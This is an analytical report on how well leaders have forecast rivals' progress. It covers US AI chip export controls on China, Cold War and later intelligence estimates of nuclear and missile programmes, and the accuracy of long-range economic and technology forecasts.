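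### Rented chips and copied models

Chinese firms that couldn't buy the best American AI chips could still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as sales to China fell. The US also relaxed its policy in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, stopped presuming it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began to review them case by case.

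In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule restricting remote access to computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies already renting out more than this have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so that period ends in mid-February 2027.

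Some effects seem to have appeared already. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. Given the 90-day period, these effects probably came from earlier restrictions or from data centre operators acting before they had to.

American companies are also trying to stop *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. The warning that China's lag could grow to nine months depends on these defences and the chip limits working. Nobody has measured how much either has added to the lag.

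### When the follower works harder

In the catch-up model, controls reduce δ, the rate of diffusion. The follower in the earlier example settled 10 units, or 3.3 years, behind its leader. If controls halve δ and nothing else changes, the gap eventually settles at 20 units, or 6.7 years.

But if the follower responds by doubling its own research from 1 unit a year to 2, the gap stays at 10 and the leader gains nothing. If the leader later halts, the follower catches up in about 4 years instead of 5.5, because it now depends less on copying.

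China did increase its effort after the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales. In 2019 it started an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad. But making more of its own chips was already government policy by 2015, so the controls can't be the only cause. China also hid the work. Reuters found that engineers at the Shenzhen laboratory used false names even with one another. Because of this secrecy, Western forecasters were still predicting that a prototype was many years away after China had built one.

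### Removing the wish for a weapon

A leader can also promise to defend a follower so that it doesn't need a weapon of its own. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons decades ago, and neither has. South Korea started its nuclear weapons project when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country. It gave the project up under American pressure and still has no bomb almost fifty years later. By comparison, the strikes on Iran appear to have delayed it by about six months.

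*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) found that states with security guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. But France decided to build a bomb after five years in NATO, partly because its leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend French ones. It is also hard to separate the effect of a guarantee from the effect of the pressure that came with it. The United States, for example, could threaten to withdraw its protection from South Korea.

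This approach works best when the follower fears someone other than the leader. A rival that fears the leader itself has to trust the leader's promise not to attack, and recent history has made such promises harder to trust. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain signed assurances in 1994, and Russia invaded it in 2014. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011.

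## Which forecasts of rivals' weapons failed, and in which direction?

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb years earlier than American officials expected. A decade later they expected Sweden, Japan and Italy to build bombs, but none ever did. Forecasts since then have made both errors, sometimes about the same country.

### The Soviet bomb

In the late 1940s, American intelligence agencies thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Groves, who had run the American project, said it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. The Soviet test came in August 1949. Three weeks later, before the news had reached everyone who needed it, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

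Groves based his estimate on what American companies told him about Soviet industry. In May 1945 he telephoned an official at DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford and once built an ammonia plant in Moscow. The official said Soviet mechanics were so unskilled that they "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". He doubted that the Soviets would live long enough to copy Hanford, even if they had the blueprints.

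On 1 June four executives whose firms had worked on the American plants spoke to the committee planning postwar nuclear policy. DuPont's president thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build something like Hanford if it had the basic plans. Westinghouse's president thought the Soviets might get a different kind of plant fully working in about three years with the help of captured Germans. A vice president of Union Carbide said a third kind would take them at least ten years without American knowledge. After the meeting, Groves was more confident in his own estimate of 20 years.

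He should probably have been less confident after the meeting. A country needs only one of these plants for a first bomb, so the shorter estimates mattered more than the longest. The Soviet Union had stolen plans and followed the Hanford route, and it started its first large reactor in June 1948, three years after the meeting.

In 1948 Groves told readers of a popular magazine that the Soviets would need more than a decade to build a bomb, even if America had sent them all its blueprints. One American plant had required 12,000 construction drawings. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way you did. The Americans had built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which would work, and a follower didn't have to repeat that. Groves also counted on the United States and Britain having bought up most of the world's rich uranium ore, but the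 Soviet Union mined poorer ore on a huge scale, much of it in East Germany.

The agencies' error is easier to forgive. In 1946 the analysts admitted that they had little real information, and they based their estimate on American experience and what they knew of Soviet science and industry. If Holloway is right that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 without its spies, their range of 1950 to 1953 was about right for a country without stolen plans. But they had some reason to allow for spying, since a Soviet embassy clerk who defected in Canada in September 1945 had revealed that the Soviet Union had atomic spies.

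Truman doesn't seem to have made a calculation. After the Soviet test he wondered aloud how "those Asiatics" had done it, and in January 1953, just after leaving office, he said publicly that he wasn't convinced the Soviets had a working bomb.

According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton's later book *The Nuclear Spies* argues that American intelligence did well against Germany's nuclear project because Groves controlled the whole effort, and badly against the Soviet one because nobody had similar control. That may help to explain why the Americans knew so little about the Soviet project, but not the worst of the numerical forecasts, which came from Groves himself.

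### Did the agencies become too cautious or too alarmed?

After 1949 nobody in Washington could dismiss Soviet engineers, and forecasts of Soviet weapons improved. Smith compared some of these forecasts with what happened in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*. He helped write the estimates, so he was not a neutral judge, but he gives the dates. The last line of the table adds an outcome that came after he wrote.

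| Soviet weapon | Year of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1950 | 1952 | 1954 |
| Hydrogen bomb test | March 1953 | Possible by mid-1955 | August 1953 |
| ICBM | 1954 | About 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | 1960 |
| Satellite | 1955 | Possible by 1958 | October 1957 |
| Missile defence | 1959 | 1963–1966 | 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1965 | 1970–1975 | About 1975 |

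The agencies predicted the hydrogen bomb and the ICBM too late, the bomber and missile defence too early, and the other two weapons at about the right time. Their hydrogen bomb forecast was also nearly right if measured against the November 1955 test instead. So the agencies did not consistently underestimate Soviet progress. Smith claimed that no important Soviet weapon in 15 or 20 years had appeared without some warning in the estimates. That seems fair on this evidence, though he chose which weapons to list.

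The agencies did much worse on how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. After its first successful ICBM test in 1957, they greatly overestimated how many it would have ready around 1961, and American politicians argued about a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The agencies had very little hard information, and Smith thinks they based their estimate mainly on American experts' opinions of how many missiles a country *could* build after a successful test. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The agencies' forecasts of the Soviet missile force in the later 1960s were then much too low.

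### Bombs that never came

In June 1957, American analysts began to assess systematically which other countries might build nuclear weapons. They thought up to ten had the potential. They were nearly certain that a growing number would have the bomb within a decade, and they gave Japan an even chance. They didn't know that France had already made its basic decisions on nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a collection of declassified papers.

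In March 1963 President Kennedy warned the public that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By the end of 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never announced its weapons, and India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal.

Kennedy drew on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) lists the eight countries that McNamara thought might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. By Hymans's dates, only China and Israel had them by then. India and South Africa followed within six years, and the other four never acquired them.

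Kennedy was forecasting what might happen unless governments acted. They then did act, with a partial test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Lavoy says the spread slowed considerably once President Johnson made stopping it a priority. We can't tell how many countries would have built weapons otherwise, so the gap between 15 and 7 is partly a forecasting error and perhaps partly a success of policy.

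The intelligence agencies were already less worried about proliferation than Kennedy. In the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963), they wrote that they didn't expect widespread proliferation over the next ten years. The analysts thought eight countries could build a weapon and a means of delivering it within a decade. They estimated how long each would need from a decision to a first test, except for China, which they believed had already started. The CIA released a fuller text in March 2026, including much of the previously withheld discussion of Israel.

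| Country | Time to a first test |
|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years |
| Israel, Sweden | 2–3 years |
| India, West Germany | 4–5 years |
| Italy, Japan | 5–6 years |
| China | Early 1964 possible, late 1964 or beyond more likely |

McNamara's study gives the same number of years for each of the first seven countries. So the public warning matched the secret estimate on these countries' capabilities but differed on what they would choose to do. The agencies saw that cost, public opinion, allies and a lack of strong motives were holding most of them back.

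Most of these times can't be checked, because they depend on conditions that were never met. Smith complains that estimates are full of such predictions. Canada, for example, never decided to build a bomb, so nobody knows whether it would have needed one year or five.

The estimate for China was good. China tested a bomb in October 1964. But the analysts were partly lucky, because they expected China to use plutonium from a small reactor they thought they had seen, and the bomb used uranium. In August 1964, when photographs showed that a test site was nearly ready, they concluded that China still lacked the material for a bomb and would probably not test before the end of the year.

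The forecasters underestimated how quickly China would progress after its first nuclear test. They thought it would need about two years after the test to produce a crude weapon, and that it would probably have no medium-range missile until the late 1960s. China dropped a nuclear bomb from an aircraft seven months after the test, and in October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

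The agencies underestimated Israel's progress toward a weapon. In 1963 they thought Israel would probably try to produce one within several years, but that only China had already started. By Hymans's dates, Israel had started in 1958. The CIA was further off in December 1964, when it judged that Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive cites the historian Avner Cohen's finding that Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967.

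### What the reviews found

Famous mistakes don't show how often forecasters go wrong. Several researchers have tried to count more systematically, and at first sight they disagree.

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons made by intelligence agencies and independent experts from the start of the Cold War onward. Most of the forecasts were too pessimistic, and the independent experts' were more pessimistic than the agencies'. In every period, the weapons spread more slowly than most experts expected. The experts worried mainly about industrialised countries until China's nuclear test in 1964, and mainly about developing countries after it.

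In *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, Montgomery and Mount looked at American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, and they put most of the blame on policy. Because the sample is limited to states that tried, it leaves out many of the false alarms, such as Belgium and the Netherlands, and so should understate how alarmist the agencies were.

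Nicholas Miller, in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), scored a larger and more uniform set of judgments, close to 200 American statements from 1957 to 1966 about whether a particular country was seeking nuclear weapons or would do so. He counted a statement as correct if the analysts gave a claim odds above 50% and it proved true, or below 50% and it proved false. Close to 80% were correct.

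Averaging obscures a large change. The counts below follow from the percentages in *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. A false alarm is a wrong judgment that a country was seeking weapons or would seek them, and a miss is a wrong judgment that it wasn't or wouldn't.

| | 1957–1958 | 1960–1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments Miller could test | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
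| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 |
| Score from always answering "no" | 58% | 64% |

In 1957 and 1958 the analysts did worse than someone who answered "no" every time. They were also badly overconfident. Only six of the 14 judgments that Miller treated as certain came true. In the 1960s they did much better than someone who always answered "no", and most of their remaining errors were failures to predict something that happened.

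Miller thinks the analysts learned from their early failures. He argues that the new spy satellites don't explain the improvement, because they mostly photographed countries other than the ones where the forecasts improved, and that Kennedy's priorities don't explain it either, since accuracy had already risen by 1960. What the analysts learned may have been fairly narrow, though. At least 14 of the 18 early false alarms concerned seven countries: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Once the analysts stopped expecting friendly industrial democracies to build bombs, most of the errors disappeared.

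Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares how American, British and West German intelligence judged the nuclear programs of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It uses formal assessments written for senior officials, many of which he found in archives or got declassified. Clear overestimates were a minority, and the agencies habitually inflated the danger only where they expected an arms race.

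Forecasts about India erred in both directions. In October 1964, days after China's test, the Americans thought India could have about a dozen bombs by 1970, but India seems to have been able to deliver a weapon only around 1990. The focus on China then led to the opposite error. In December 1973 the British thought India was unlikely to develop weapons unless China prepared a large attack or Pakistan took practical steps towards a bomb, though they mentioned a possible "peaceful" explosion. India tested its device five months later. The Americans gave no warning either, although in 1972 they had put the chance of such a test within several years at roughly even. Both had also assumed that India wouldn't use a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make a bomb. After the test, the agencies overestimated how eager India was to build an arsenal.

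Argentina had no comparable rival, and the agencies mostly judged it correctly, though they missed a secret enrichment plant. A former Argentine official recalled that when an American attaché asked to see the site, his hosts camouflaged everything and sent him away without letting him talk to anyone.

Bollfrass found that the intelligence agencies usually described a country's facilities well but judged its intentions badly. More intelligence improved the descriptions but didn't reliably improve the judgments. Sometimes the country's government hadn't made up its mind.

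The sharpest conflict is between Montgomery and Mount's study and a wider count by Bollfrass. In Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, Bollfrass reported that well over 90% of British and American estimates were correct, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

Part of this conflict comes from the period studied. In Miller's figures, false alarms far outnumbered misses in the 1950s and the balance then reversed, so a study that includes the 1950s will find more alarmism than one that begins in the 1960s. The unit probably matters too. Suppose agencies write ten reports on each of ten countries, and for each country eight are right, one is too high and one is too low. A researcher who judges each country by its worst exaggeration will call all ten overestimated, while one who counts reports will find 80% correct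 and the errors split evenly between too high and too low. The choice of unit can explain a disagreement about how common errors are, but a ratio of ten to one in the opposite direction is hard to explain unless the studies also define errors differently. Until someone scores the same documents by both sets of rules, it seems safest to rely on Miller for the early period and to treat Bollfrass's ratio as uncertain.

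### Missiles that could reach the United States

In November 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that over the next 15 years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states. Critics in Congress thought this was complacent and objected that it left out Alaska and Hawaii.

Congress set up a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. In July 1998 it concluded that North Korea and Iran could each have a missile able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to build one, and Iraq within ten. It added that the United States might not learn of such a decision for years. Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but the launch made the commission's forecast look right.

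In 1999 the agencies changed their approach and wrote that over the next 15 years the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably one from Iran and possibly one from Iraq. When those 15 years ended, none of the three had successfully tested an ICBM. North Korea first did so in July 2017.

The widely attacked 1995 estimate was correct. The commission's forecast is harder to judge because it counts from a decision that outsiders can't date. If North Korea had already decided by the 1998 launch, it took at least 19 years rather than the five the commission forecast.

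A much shorter forecast failed in the other direction. According to a New York Times report that Bollfrass discusses, the incoming Trump administration was told in 2017 that it had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea flew its first ICBM that July and another in November that seemed able to reach the whole United States, though the tests didn't show that a warhead would survive reentry. Kim Jong Un had sharply increased the pace of missile testing since taking power in 2011, so the slow record of previous decades had become a poor guide. Bollfrass notes that much older warnings had predicted roughly when North Korea would be able to reach the American mainland.

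### Iraq, too low and then too high

Before the 1991 Gulf War, most American estimates put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away. After the war, inspectors concluded that Iraq might have needed only one to three more years. Air planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite mistake. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it got the material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its weapons programme in 1991 and never rebuilt it.

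The first error probably helped to cause the second. Analysts who had once missed a large hidden programme were reluctant to conclude from a lack of evidence that none existed. Saddam Hussein made that conclusion harder to reach, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons. But analysts had reports from international inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by the time of the invasion.

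According to *Weapons grade*, Koch's profile of Montgomery, Montgomery sees the failure to find weapons in Iraq in 2003 as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. The 1991 error doesn't fit that pattern, because the agencies had underestimated Iraq's program. India after 1974 and North Korea after 1998 look more like the Iraqi case, in that a surprise led the agencies to expect too much from that country in the following years.

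### How well can experts see 25 years ahead?

Intelligence estimates rarely cover more than the next 10 or 15 years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed the probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for the spread of nuclear weapons and for changes to national borders over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

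The usual score for this kind of forecast is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that got the bomb than to a randomly chosen country that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses these results, reports an AUC of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on 25-year nuclear forecasts. The specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast.

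These scores are very high, but the paper suggests that most of the questions were fairly easy and that the forecasters may have been unusually good. Few countries have acquired the bomb since 1988, so the scores depend on a handful of positive cases. The AUC also measures only how well the forecasters ranked countries by likelihood. An expert in 1988 who gave North Korea a 90% chance of getting the bomb, and Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea 60% each, would have ranked the four perfectly. But those probabilities imply 2.7 new nuclear states, and only North Korea became one.

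This helps reconcile the study with Yusuf's. Experts can be good at judging which countries are likeliest to build a bomb and still overestimate how many will.

### Are determined rivals faster than expected, and everyone else slower?

The cases so far suggest that forecasters underestimate the speed of able and determined rivals, and overestimate how many others will build weapons and how fast. They underestimated the Soviet Union in 1949 and North Korea in 2017, and overestimated Sweden, Japan, Iraq in 2003, and Iran, which the CIA's director thought in 1992 could have a bomb by 2000.

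Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to show the same pattern. Suppose someone correctly gives each of ten states a 50% chance of getting the bomb within ten years, and five do. Looking back, people will call those five determined and say that the forecaster underestimated them, and that he exaggerated the threat from the other five. To test the pattern fairly, we need to know which countries looked determined before the outcome.

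McNamara's 1963 study also rated each country's motivation to build nuclear weapons, so those ratings can be given a small test. Leaving aside France, which already had the bomb, the study rated China's motivation high and Israel's and Egypt's moderate to high. China and Israel went on to build nuclear weapons. Of the ten countries rated low or very low, only India did, though the study added that much depended on China for both India and Japan. These ratings predicted much better than the list of eight countries or Kennedy's warning, both of which gave too much weight to what countries were able to do.

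The second half of the pattern therefore fits forecasts of the number of new nuclear states well, at least those made in the 1950s and early 1960s and later ones by independent experts. It mostly can't be tested on forecasts of how quickly states would build weapons, because a country that never starts a weapons program has no development time to compare with the forecast.

The evidence for the first half is weaker. The 1963 estimates were about right on the date of China's first test, but China was able to deliver a bomb sooner than they predicted. Bollfrass adds that British and American intelligence underestimated Pakistan's progress even though they were watching Khan's purchases. But the agencies expected Soviet jet bombers and missile defences too early, and far more Soviet ICBMs than appeared. They did not consistently underestimate the Soviet Union once it had shown what it could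 do.

The largest underestimate, Groves's forecast of 20 years, came from judging the Soviet Union incapable. A leading country that applies the pattern by first sorting its rivals into capable and incapable could repeat his mistake, because Groves would have put the Soviet Union in the wrong group in 1945. Motivation was easier to judge. Even the Americans who thought the Soviet Union couldn't build a bomb quickly had little doubt that it wanted one.

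## Which forecasts about whole societies and technologies failed?

For about twenty years, the best-selling economics textbook in the United States included a forecast that the Soviet economy was likely to overtake the American one, but it never came close. During the same period, well-known economists expected little from Asian countries that were about to grow very fast. Technology forecasts also have a mixed record, and how accurate they appear depends heavily on how they are scored.

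### Overtaking dates that kept moving

The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* put Soviet output at about half the American level and growing faster. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), Samuelson thought Soviet output would pass American output as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By 1980 he had moved the dates to 2002 and 2012, without acknowledging that the earlier forecast was failing.

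Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006) describes the 1961 edition's chart, which began in 1960 with American output at twice the Soviet level. The Soviet economy had to grow 2.9 percentage points a year faster than the American one to catch up by 1984, or 1.9 points faster to catch up by 1997. At those rates, Soviet output would have been between 73% and 89% of the American level by 1980.

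But Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks kept the ratio of American to Soviet output constant for two decades while still claiming that the Soviet economy was growing faster. If the ratio was still 2 in 1980, Samuelson's new dates for the Soviet economy to catch up required it to grow 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points a year faster than the American economy. That is slightly more than he had assumed in 1961, even though the gap hadn't narrowed in the twenty years since. Angus Maddison later estimated that Soviet output was about 41% of American output in 1960 and 40% in 1980.

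Bradford DeLong has defended the economists who expected the Soviet Union to catch up. Bryan Caplan answers him in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. DeLong starts from a standard equation for output,

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour and A is how well the economy uses them. A was lower in the Soviet Union, but these economists saw no strong tendency for the proportional gap in A to widen. If it stays the same, a country that invests more of its output than the leader will gain ground.

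But if α is a third, doubling the share of output invested eventually raises output per worker by 41%, and then the extra growth stops. A country that had settled at half the leader's level would rise to 71% of it. It would match the leader only if α were a half. So even on DeLong's reasoning, catching up was more likely than overtaking.

His defence works better for the 1961 forecast than for the later ones, which had two decades of evidence against them. Levy and Peart trace the optimism partly to an assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient and to the textbooks' neglect of its institutions. Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* reports that rivals to Samuelson's textbook also kept overestimating the Soviet Union from one edition to the next.

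Japan is a harder case, because it really had been catching up. In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Paul Krugman calculated that if pre-1973 growth rates had continued, Japan would have passed the United States in income per head by 1985 and in total output by 1998.

Japan's growth slowed after 1973, but its rise soon looked unstoppable again. At market exchange rates, its output went from about a third of America's in 1985 to a little over 70% in 1995. Extending that trend would have put Japan level with America in 1999. But the whole increase came from the yen, which had risen to about two and a half times its 1985 value against the dollar. By 2024, after three decades of slow growth and a fall in the yen, Japan's output was about 14% of America's.

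### Expecting too little from Asia

In 1961 the development economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan projected the incomes of poor countries through 1976 to estimate how much aid they would need. He greatly underestimated South Korea and Taiwan, where income per head roughly tripled over those 15 years, growing about 7% a year.

Gunnar Myrdal's *Asian Drama* (1968) was gloomier and much more famous. Myrdal, a Swedish economist, spent about ten years on the study, which covered South and Southeast Asia. He thought that many of the region's governments were "soft states", which passed laws and drew up plans but couldn't make people follow them. He also thought that poverty, attitudes and weak institutions kept one another in place.

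Income per head in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand more than tripled in the thirty years before the Asian financial crisis of 1997. But Myrdal wrote mostly about India, where income per head grew by less than 2% a year until about 1980, and Burma stayed very poor for much longer. He also made few predictions with dates. He seems to have been right about some countries for a decade or more and badly wrong about others, without giving readers much help in telling which would be which.

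### Official growth forecasts are usually too high

Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, found that when IMF and World Bank staff assess whether countries can carry their debts, their long-range growth forecasts are higher than past growth around the world would justify. Ho and Mauro also compared the IMF's main published forecasts with actual growth and found that longer-range forecasts overestimated it more.

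Ho and Mauro's *Rapid Growth in Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* used forecasts up to 20 years ahead for more than 100 countries. Forecasters expected fast growth to last longer than it did, and they expected growth in slow-growing economies to rise above the average.

Errors of this kind become large over 20 years. Suppose a country has been growing by 7% a year and a forecaster expects 6% from now on, but growth falls to 3.5%. The forecaster expects income to reach 3.2 times its present level, but it only doubles, so the forecast is about 60% too high.

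The IMF (2019) found the same bias in forecasts of world growth. Forecasts made ten years ahead were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. One financial crisis accounts for much of this error, so the evidence is weaker than ten misses out of eleven might suggest. Lenders' forecasts may also be unusually optimistic, since a country's debts look easier to repay if its economy is expected to grow quickly. A leader's own analysts don't have that reason to overestimate a rival's growth, but they may have others, such as wanting a bigger defence budget.

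### How often do technology forecasts come true?

Several researchers have scored old technology forecasts. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts as part of a project for the US Defense Department.

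Carie Mullins, a member of the same team, expanded that project in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guessing. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) then scored 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, 128 of them about technology.

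The most favourable result is in Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel.

| Review | Forecasts scored | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for 2000 | A good average rating from eight judges | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, over various periods | The event happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
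| Mullins | 128, at least 10 years ahead | The same | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for about 2020 | A working system existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the spread comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues and Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period in either direction, so a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 counted as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, at any time before the deadline, any developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or begun to use it, even experimentally. They had Army scientists score each forecast from 0 to 1, so their 76% is an average score. Some forecasts would have scored 1 under their rules but failed under Mullins's.

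Albright's rule was lenient in another way. His judges rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 meaning "not yet", and an average of 2 or better counted as accurate. A forecast with four ratings of 1 and four of 3 would pass, even though half the judges thought it hadn't come true yet. Even with this lenient scoring, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations chances of up to about 83%, which suggests that they thought those on the main list were even more likely.

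A common objection to all these reviews is that judges give vague forecasts the benefit of the doubt. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which a judge could reasonably mark right or wrong. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their experts had to guess what some forecasters had meant.

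However, vagueness doesn't always raise the score. The weather forecast came from a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study's forecasts needed more interpretation than most in Mullins's sample, yet only 16% succeeded. The study predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. Bazookas had existed since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading the forecast. A generous judge would have called it right. The hit rates therefore depend partly on the judges' habits, which is hard to correct for afterwards.

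### What the scores can't tell a leader

Mullins concludes that every method did better than a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. But expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time. Expert opinion passed because the test was whether a method did significantly *worse* than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to show that. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, doesn't find the comparison with guessing convincing.

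The comparison between methods is also shaky. Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, three times as often as those from expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so the result may reflect one weak document. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting *whether* something would happen and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. Mullins's figures don't support the finding about experts, since only about a third of the events they forecast happened at all, compared with two-thirds of those forecast from numerical trends.

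Mullins also reports that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This covers only the 236 events that happened, out of 423 in the main analysis. Forecasters expected many of the others, but they never happened. If those forecasts count as too early, the forecasts look considerably more optimistic overall.

None of these hit rates counts technologies that appeared without being forecast, so a forecaster could have a perfect score on 81 technologies and still have missed the most important one. Kott and Perconti call this error just as serious as forecasting a technology that doesn't appear, because a country that doesn't foresee an important weapon may first encounter it when an enemy has it.

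The most consistent finding is that some fields are easier to forecast than others. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather and process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. An older review by George Wise, which O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* summarises, found success rates from 18% in housing to 78% in the best field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs had been falling steadily for years.

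Even in computing, experts can expect too little progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating AI progress. Benchmarks measure how AI systems perform on tests, so these results don't show that the same experts were wrong about how soon people would use the systems.

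### What caused the errors, and how to spot them

The forecasts of Japanese dominance and many of the official growth forecasts extended real recent trends. Samuelson made a worse mistake by extending a trend that his own figures no longer showed. Yet extending numerical trends was among the best ways to forecast technology, probably because computing costs fell steadily for decades, whereas a country's growth tends to regress to the mean.

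A forecaster should be suspicious of a trend that is shorter than the period it is used to forecast, such as the ten years of a rising yen. Another bad sign is a predicted overtaking date that stays equally far in the future as time passes. Between 1961 and 1980, Samuelson's earliest date moved 18 years later.

**Judging a society by its culture.** Ha-Joon Chang's *Bad Samaritans* (2007) quotes an Australian consultant who toured Japanese factories in 1915 and told officials that the workers seemed easy-going and unconcerned about time. Around the same time, Max Weber argued that Confucianism had held back capitalism in China. By the 1980s, writers were crediting Confucianism with East Asia's success. Culture doesn't help people forecast failure or success if they can use the same culture to explain both. A useful check is to look for a society with a similar culture but a very different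 economy, such as North Korea when judging South Korea.

Forecasters still need to consider institutions, since ignoring them was part of what went wrong with the Soviet forecasts. Low school enrolment or a government that can't collect taxes is an obstacle, and an outsider can see whether it is changing. Myrdal made this kind of argument about the "soft state", and it failed where governments became more effective than he expected. It is therefore a warning sign when a forecaster treats a present weakness as permanent without saying what would end it.

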